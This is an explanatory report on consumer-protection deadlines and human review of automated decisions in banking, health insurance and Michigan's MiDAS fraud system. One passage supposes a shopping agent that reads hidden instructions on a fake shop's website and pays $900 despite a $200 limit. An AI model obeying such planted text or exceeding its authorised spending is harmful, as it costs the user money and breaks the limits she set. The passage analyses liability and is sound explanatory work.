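Customers must normally report an error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, and a phone call is enough. The bank may ask for written confirmation within ten business days, and if none arrives, it does not have to give provisional credit. But it cannot wait for the letter before starting its investigation. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists other delays that examiners cite, such as making the customer visit a branch, file a police report or first take the dispute to the merchant.

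A bank that suspects a claim on an ordinary account is false must still either finish investigating within ten business days or provisionally credit the customer. The customer therefore bears the cost of an undecided case for the first ten business days, and the bank bears it after that. Internal protocols often don't specify who bears this cost.

The CFPB had not changed these deadlines as of early October 2026, though two related projects were open. It plans to amend its 2016 rule on prepaid accounts, the kind of account in the Bank of America case, but the law firm Venable (2026) lists that project at the earliest stage, before any proposal. The other project covers disclosures for money transfers abroad, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) gives November 2026 as the expected date for its final rule.

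### One disputed transfer during an outage

Suppose a customer phones her bank on Monday 1 March to report a $900 online transfer to a stranger. The bank's claims system can pay or refuse small claims by itself, but only after a guardrail checks each proposed decision against the customer's login and device records. On day 3, the guardrail stops working.

| Date | What happens | What the bank does |
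|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Customer phones | Starts investigating promptly |
| Thursday 4 March (day 3) | Guardrail goes down | Stops automatic decisions and continues the investigation by hand |
| Monday 8 March | Guardrail works again | Reruns the check on claims from the outage |
| Monday 15 March (10th business day) | The stranger's bank has not replied | Credits $900 plus any interest |
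| Wednesday 17 March | Investigation continues | Has told the customer the amount and date of the credit by now |
| Monday 29 March | Investigation ends | Decides whether an error occurred |
| Thursday 1 April | Third business day after the investigation | Has reported the result by now |
| Thursday 15 April (45th day) | Final deadline | Would have had to finish by now |

Stopping the automatic decisions and rerunning the check are sensible steps that the bank has to plan for itself. Regulation E sets the other steps, and the outage doesn't change any of its deadlines. On 4 March the bank still has to examine the customer's transaction history and other relevant records. Under the official commentary, the bank can't limit its review to the payment instruction when other information about the account could help settle the claim. If the records are readable and only the automated comparison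 has failed, a person can make the comparison.

If the bank finds on 29 March that the customer was right, it has one business day to correct the error, according to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*. It then tells her that the credit is final. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* explains that if the bank finds no error, it must tell her so in writing and say that she can ask for the documents it relied on. It can't remove the $900 that night. One permitted method is to notify her of the debit date and take the money five business days after the notice, so a letter sent on 1 April allows a debit on 8 April.

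If a longer outage left 2,000 claims averaging $900 undecided on the tenth day, the bank would have to advance $1.8 million. If 15% of the claims turned out to be false and the bank recovered half of that money, it would lose $135,000. An outage plan should therefore name someone who can authorise provisional credits in bulk, since the staff who normally approve them one at a time may not finish by 15 March.

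### When a bank misses the deadline

A bank that misses a deadline under Regulation E is breaking the law, but the customer's claim does not automatically become valid, and the bank still has to decide it. A customer who sues can recover her actual losses, an additional $100 to $1,000 and her legal costs. A court can award triple the actual losses if the bank failed to give provisional credit in time and either did not investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for rejecting the claim. It can also do so if the bank knowingly reached a conclusion that the evidence could not support.

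The Act gives banks a defence for unintentional errors that happen despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. Errors caused by a short outage might qualify if the bank had a tested fallback. A strategy of skipping investigations because there are too many would be hard to describe as an unintentional error.

### Regulation B's 30 days for loans

Health insurers have deadlines for approving treatment, and Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets deadlines for lenders. A lender has 30 days after receiving a consumer's completed application to notify her that it has approved the loan, refused it or made a counteroffer. If it refuses, it must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

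If the application is incomplete, the lender can refuse it for that reason or send a notice of incompleteness within 30 days. The notice must list what is missing, set a reasonable deadline for supplying it, and warn that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. If the applicant does not reply in time, the lender can close the file without further notice.

The lender can use this notice only to ask for things the applicant can supply, such as a tax record when her payslip doesn't match her bank statements. If the lender's own affordability check is down, it can't ask her to complete anything and has to use reasonable diligence to get the information itself. If her completed application arrived on 1 March, she should have an answer by 31 March, even if the check is still down. Every deadline in the lender's record of an undecided case, including any extension from a senior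 manager, has to fall before that date.

Here too, missing the deadline doesn't turn the application into an approval. The applicant can sue for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and regulators can also act. Regulation B excuses a late notice caused by an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error, if the lender can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors and it corrects the error as soon as possible. That could cover letters that a server failed to send, but it is less likely to cover 400 applications that sat in a queue for five weeks because nobody was responsible for them.

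The CFPB amended Regulation B in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026. *CFPB Rule Summaries*, published by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, lists the rule as effective from 21 July. *CFPB Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Compliance* (Kaplinsky, 2026) describes it as a change in the bureau's approach to enforcing fair-lending law. The rule deals with discrimination, not the timing of notices, so the 30-day periods still apply.

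### When an AI agent made the payment

Suppose a customer lets a shopping agent spend up to $200 on running shoes. The agent reads hidden instructions on a fake shop's website and sends the shop $900 from her account. She gets no shoes and reports the payment to her bank.

The law is unsettled on whether the payment was unauthorised. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The customer can argue that she never authorised a payment of $900 or a payment to a fraudster. The bank can reply that software is not a legal person, so she made the payment herself with a faulty tool.

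If the law instead treats the agent's developer as the person who made the payment, she may still lose. Under the official commentary, consumers who give their card or login to someone else, such as a family member or co-worker, are liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or login by fraud, but here the criminal only tricked the agent that already had them, and obtained neither.

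The CFPB has not resolved the matter. In January 2025 it proposed an interpretation of how Regulation E applies to newer digital payments, Payments Dive reported, but it later withdrew the proposal, according to PolicyRisk's *CFPB Hits Pause on Fancy Payment Rules*. The protection also covers only consumers' accounts, so the furniture maker whose agent pays suppliers would depend on its contract with the bank.

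The rules on deadlines are clearer than the rules on liability. Once the customer alleges an unauthorised transfer, the bank has to investigate, which includes finding out whether the agent had authority. It has ten business days to reach a view on that unsettled legal question or give her the money provisionally. The best evidence would be her $200 limit and a record of what the agent read and did, but the developer probably holds that record and may have no contract with the bank. A bank that lets customers connect agents to their accounts can require access to those records before the first payment. It should also ask the customer when she first calls whether she wants to cut off the agent, because otherwise she may be liable for the next $900 too.

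## Human review of automated health-insurance denials

US health insurers generally can't let a filter refuse claims without human review, as Bank of America did, because Medicare's rules and many state laws require a clinician to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. But a doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show that the doctor read the file. Patients have sued Cigna over a system called PxDx and UnitedHealth over a prediction tool called nH Predict. Both disputes are about whether doctors made the decisions or merely signed them, and no court has ruled on that question in either case.

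### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For certain tests and procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay. When a claim arrives, software checks its procedure and diagnosis against that list. Cigna pays matching claims automatically and sends mismatches to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that the medical directors did not open patients' files. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches, and one doctor described clicking through 50 in ten seconds. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At five minutes per claim, that would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

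Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials. A $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna called the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor also seems to have consulted van Terheyden's records, so a reviewer can read a patient's file and still repeat the original mistake.

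Batch signing also made small claims worth denying. Former executives said that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor check the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a conventional review could cost.

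Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. The Cigna Group describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without algorithms or AI, and says medical directors review the mismatches. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays most claims in the system, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna also says that it reviews these claims after treatment, so a denial doesn't prevent anyone from getting care.

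The patient still gets the bill. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so it matters little here whether PxDx counts as AI. The 1% figure measures how often Cigna denies claims this way, but not how many of those denials were right.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over Cigna's use of PxDx to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* to extend deadlines (2026). The two remaining named plaintiffs proposed to file their request to represent other patients by 29 October, with the last brief due in March 2027.

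### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

After leaving hospital, an older patient may need weeks of daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long that care will last. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which began managing this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and was bought by UnitedHealth the following year.

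The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to the newsletter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken's medical records show the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies almost all the allegations about its own conduct.

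In the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), the patients allege that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors "adhere precisely" to the prediction, with no freedom to judge a case on its merits. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages.

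UnitedHealth Group describes a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a case meets Medicare's requirements, it goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information. The company calls nH Predict a support tool that helps patients and staff plan for future care.

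This arrangement is sensible in principle because a coordinator can approve care quickly but only a doctor can deny it. However, both accounts could be partly true. A doctor might review every proposed denial while coordinators, under pressure to meet a target, refer patients as soon as the predicted number of days runs out. The doctor would then decide individual cases, but nH Predict would largely determine which patients faced a possible denial and when.

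The court has not settled the main disagreements:

| Question | Patients' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denies coverage? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Doctors, after individual review | Undecided |
| What is nH Predict for? | Deciding when coverage ends | Planning care | Undecided |
| Could staff depart from the prediction? | No | Yes, because clinicians decide | Undecided, but the company must produce pay and performance records |

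In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients proceed with claims that UnitedHealth breached its contract and the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the patients can win by showing that the company broke this promise, without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate.

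The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to give the patients documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also produce pay and performance records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, but it can withhold the tool's source code and data. The personnel records are probably more useful in this dispute than the code, because they can show what happened to staff who disagreed with the prediction.

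The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the patients' account, but it doesn't show whether the tool, a change in policy or something else caused the increase. The judge also deferred ruling on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The deadline for producing the documents moved to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On 1 September, the court extended the patients' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). When UnitedHealth filed its answer on 4 September, the court had not certified a class, so the named patients did not yet represent anyone else. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, in which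 the *Scheduling Order* (2025) allows arguments over class certification to run until 22 December 2026.

### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

The nH Predict complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often cite the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only appealed denials. If there were 100,000 denials, patients would have appealed 200 and won 180, and nobody would have rechecked the other 99,800. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to more than 99%.

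HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Successful appeals therefore reversed at least 307,000 denials, or nearly 10% of the total. The share of denials that were wrong is probably higher than that, since many people who would have won never appealed, but well below 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also depend on new documents, so the first reviewer may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

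A low appeal rate doesn't show that patients accept the decisions. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said many patients would simply pay a bill for a few hundred dollars. In a May 2023 letter to Cigna, also reported by ProPublica, Representative Rodgers wrote that if the company's reversal rate resembled the roughly 80% for Medicare Advantage, its customers were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. That comparison is uncertain because PxDx deals with cheap tests that patients have already had.

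An insurer that relies on appeals to find its errors will miss most of them, so it also needs to audit a random sample of its denials.

### What the rules require

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

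On 6 February 2024, CMS issued guidance explaining how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to help make a decision, but the decision still has to meet all the coverage rules. In an example very close to nH Predict, CMS said a tool may predict how long a patient will need care after hospital, but the insurer can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient and establish that she no longer needs that level of care. Lokken's coverage ended in 2022, before this guidance, which is one reason his estate relies on the plan's own promises.

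The insurer must give written notice at least two days before it stops covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility. The patient can then ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision, but must normally do so by noon on the day before coverage ends. This leaves a patient recovering from a fracture very little time to gather evidence, which may help explain why so few people appeal.

Separate deadlines apply to prior authorization. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide standard requests for medical services within seven calendar days, down from 14, and urgent ones within 72 hours. They can extend these deadlines in some circumstances, such as when they need more medical evidence, and must give a specific reason for any denial. As with a bank's deadlines, time lost to an outage still counts. If the insurer misses the deadline, its silence legally counts as a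 denial that the patient can appeal. The patient gets no equivalent of a bank customer's provisional credit, so she bears the consequences of the insurer's delay.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids state-regulated insurers from letting an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That broad wording makes it harder for an insurer to escape the law by arguing that its system only matches codes. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can make these decisions. Any software the insurer uses must take into account the patient's own circumstances and can't rely solely on group data.

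SB 1120 has two significant gaps. It sets no minimum time for a review, so it doesn't directly address doctors who approve denials in bulk. It also generally doesn't apply to plans in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only for administration, because federal law shields those plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also puts Medicare Advantage mostly outside state control.

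Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has long required prior authorization for very few services. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

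Under WISeR, CMS pays the review companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to refuse care and to spend as little as possible on each review. The savings alone therefore can't show whether WISeR works. CMS would also need to know how many refusals were wrong, how long clinicians spent on them, and what happened to patients who gave up.

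### How often people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, can mislead even a conscientious reviewer who sees the machine's answer. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a simulated fire in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked.

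Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors, even those trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received correct advice throughout, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the second about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average includes three cases with correct advice, so the effect of a wrong recommendation was probably about twice as large.

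*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) found that experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

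These results complicate the calculation of when to refer a loan to a person, which used a single error rate for reviewers. The inexperienced radiologists' error rate rose from about 20% to 80% when the machine was wrong. An organisation that measures its reviewers mostly on cases the machine got right will therefore overestimate how well they catch its mistakes.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI-supported hiring and lending decisions in an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2025). Participants received recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones, so their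 oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. For a lender, correcting the model would therefore be more dependable than asking loan officers to notice its bias.

A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests begin to approve them by habit. AI agents are especially likely to cause it because they may ask permission for dozens of small actions in an hour. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This figure comes from usage data rather than an experiment, and most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless actions is poorly prepared to spot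 a dangerous one. Htin describes the same decline in attention among pilots who monitor an autopilot that nearly always works.

A bank can reduce approval fatigue by requesting approval less often. In the supplier-payment example, the agent pays familiar accounts within fixed limits without asking, so an approver who sees a request knows that something unusual has happened.

### When review improves the result

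People and machines can also do better together. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, which included more than 100,000 women, software scored each woman's scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, the usual two radiologists read each scan without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The group with AI support also needed 44% fewer scan readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups.

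The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on automation bias. It does show the benefit of dividing the work differently. The radiologists looked at every original image, and the software directed extra attention to the women most likely to need it. At Cigna, the software reportedly selected claims for denial and the doctors saw no images or notes.

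Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI generally improved results when people were more accurate on their own, but adding people generally made results worse when the AI was more accurate.

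One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the software. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she knows something the software doesn't. A doctor who has read a therapist's note about a patient's balance can correct a prediction based on age and diagnosis. If she sees only the age, diagnosis and prediction, she is more likely to add errors than remove them.

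### What an effective review needs

Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence. An insurer can estimate how long that takes by timing careful reviews of a sample of files, then work out how many reviewers it needs. If it can't afford that many, it can pay the smallest claims without review, as Cigna did before it expanded PxDx. The insurer then loses money on unjustified claims, but it keeps patients from losing care or receiving a bill because it was short of doctors.

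Time to review a claim is of little use to a reviewer without independent evidence. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims in PxDx lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A reviewer with so little information can only check whether the software matched the codes correctly. She needs the clinical notes or a conversation with the patient's doctor to find out whether a test was justified.

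The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Htin calls someone who absorbs blame this way a "liability sponge." A doctor whose name appears on 60,000 denials a month fits that description. Formal permission to overrule the software is not enough if doing so requires three extra forms or lowers a bonus. The alleged naviHealth target, if it existed, would have undermined the coordinators' independence even if all of them were allowed to approve more days.

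The order in which the reviewer sees information also matters. Htin suggests that a judge should enter her reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score, and the system should then ask her to reconcile any difference. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar methods with 199 people who had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice first, ask for the AI's advice or wait for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but still followed it sometimes. They also liked these designs less, so an insurer should expect complaints from its staff.

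Having reviewers record a decision before they see the AI's makes them more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An insurer therefore also needs a way to resolve disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, such as sending the case to a second doctor.

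For a patient in a nursing facility whose predicted stay is about to end, a review might go as follows:

1. The doctor reads the latest nursing and therapy notes without seeing the predicted number of days.
2. She records whether the patient still needs daily skilled care, and which facts in the notes support her answer.
3. The system then shows her the prediction.
4. If she wants to change her answer, she has to name the fact she overlooked. The prediction itself doesn't count as one.
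5. If she decides to end coverage and the patient's own doctor disagrees, the two of them talk before the insurer sends the notice.

CMS's guidance forbids using the prediction as the reason for a denial, and the fourth step prevents this. The insurer can skip most of this procedure when a coordinator approves more care, because people don't need the same protection from an approval as from a denial.

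Reviewers should also practise on cases where the software failed. Htin argues that training has to cover how the software fails as well as how to operate it. A doctor who has seen the tool cut short the care of a patient with an infection will know to look for infections in the notes.

### Measuring the quality of review

The most common measure is the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that reviewers change. A rate of zero over many thousands of cases is a reason to investigate, but a low rate alone proves nothing, because it depends on the machine's accuracy as well as the reviewers' care. Suppose the software at each of three insurers proposes 1,000 denials:

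| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong denials proposed | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong denials that reviewers overturn | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct denials that reviewers overturn | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong denials that reach patients | 0 | 180 | 20 |

Three insurers could report the same override rate even if insurer A's reviewers made no mistakes, insurer B's missed 90% of the errors, and insurer C's did no better than chance. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by overturning the easiest cases, whether or not the denials were wrong.

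The time spent on each case is also useful mainly for finding reviews that can't have been genuine, such as those the OCC criticises in banks as "a nominal click". An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the files, but reviewers could average five minutes without reading them.

An insurer can test reviewers with planted errors, just as known-answer cases are used to test a guardrail. It adds denials it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers overturn. It should also add correct denials, since otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors should be realistic, and the system must remove all planted cases before it sends any letters.

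Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so a small drop the following month may be due to chance. The insurer can pool results over several months, or compare shifts to see whether reviewers catch fewer errors when they are tired. The planted errors should be rare, because people tend to look harder when they expect to find mistakes.

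To estimate how many real errors remain, the insurer also needs to know how often the software is wrong. It can have independent doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's answer. If they find that 5% of proposed denials are wrong, 10,000 proposals contain about 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 75% of them would overturn about 375 and miss about 125.

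The insurer can then compare that prediction with its records. If the reviewers overturned only 50 of the 10,000 denials, they missed at least 450 of the estimated 500 errors, even if every override was correct. They may have recognised which cases were planted, or the planted cases may have been easier than the real ones. Either way, the insurer has found a failure in its human review that it would have missed by checking only the planted errors. It has to recheck the denials those reviewers signed.

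## Investigating the failures of Michigan's benefit-fraud system and Cruise's robotaxi

Michigan had to recheck more than 60,000 findings of benefit fraud after its unemployment agency relied on an automated system that was usually wrong. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused people of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, often with no human involvement. Some of them did not receive compensation until 2024. In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), knew within hours that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, but it did not tell regulators clearly.

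### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

MiDAS compared claimants' reports of their income with wage records from employers. A ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how a mismatch could end in a seized tax refund:

1. MiDAS flagged the mismatch and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
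2. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If she didn't, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency.
3. If she did reply, certain answers led to the same finding, even if she said the error was unintentional.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. She had 30 days to appeal.
5. If she neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from her wages.

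The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, known as logic trees, and could not determine whether someone had meant to deceive, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

An unanswered questionnaire should have left the case undecided. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo received her last benefits in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account ten months later. She did not respond, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She later admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

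CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency automated the decisions instead. It also dropped the questionnaire's warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, which CSG had wanted to keep. But CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud and to offer fewer answers that would clear a claimant.

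CSG also recommended spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a period if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. Averaging assigns him $500 for every week, so he appears to have lied about his income in the eight weeks he was out of work.

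### How the errors came to light

Appeals were an early warning for the agency. The number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to an audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A lawyer told the station that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived.

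The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015. The US Department of Labor and Michigan's Auditor General later criticised the logic trees, the vague notices and the use of automation to decide fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that also point to a fault in importing data. MiDAS often generated fraud accusations from incomplete information.

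The scale of the problem emerged only when the state began to recheck its findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings in a first, partial review were wrong. That review covered 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), so about 20,900 findings were wrong. The number of people wrongly accused may be lower, since one person could have several cases. The agency's director lost her post in January 2017.

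### What the full re-examination found

The 93% figure is still widely quoted, but the state's complete review produced a lower one. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| Original decision | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
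|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Made by computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the 22,427 cases in the first review were all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining automated findings. An early batch that wasn't chosen at random can therefore be a poor guide to the whole.

The cases investigators received may have differed from those the computer decided alone, so the 44% figure does not prove that investigators prevented half of the errors. Staff could also use the same logic trees as the computer to make findings, so a person's involvement did not guarantee an independent judgement.

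The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals. Of these, 72% involved wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In 7.5%, the agency had not considered relevant information that arrived after the original decision.

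Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore the share of automated fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of overpayment findings that were wrong. Whether an overpayment counted as fraud still mattered a great deal to the people accused, because the penalty made up four-fifths of the money demanded from Cahoo.

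A very small audit could have exposed the problem in 2013. If 85% of findings are wrong, a random sample of three has a 99.7% chance of including at least one error. The auditor would have had to call the claimant or employer, because someone who only checked that MiDAS had followed its logic tree would have found nothing wrong.

### Court rulings and a ten-year repair

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
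| October 2013 | MiDAS opens to claimants |
| August 2015 | Agency stops automated fraud findings |
| February 2017 | Agency reaches an agreement in a federal lawsuit |
| August 2017 | Agency completes its review, with $20.8 million in refunds under way |
| July 2022 | Michigan Supreme Court lets claimants seek damages |
| October 2022 | State announces a $20 million settlement |
| January 2024 | Court gives the settlement final approval |

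The federal agreement made existing reforms binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the system's fraud findings. Michigan later passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy.

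Claimants had less success in holding individual officials liable. In 2019 a federal appeals court let their case proceed. Their allegations, as summarised in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), included fraud findings made without any human involvement. The evidence was different when the court considered the case again in 2023. In its opinion, published in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits and that the agency had sent them notices before taking any money. The court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case clearly prohibited this procedure, but it did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional.

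In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can sue the state itself for money when it violates their constitutional rights and they have no other adequate remedy. The court assumed that the claimants' allegations were true and did not rule on whether they had proved them.

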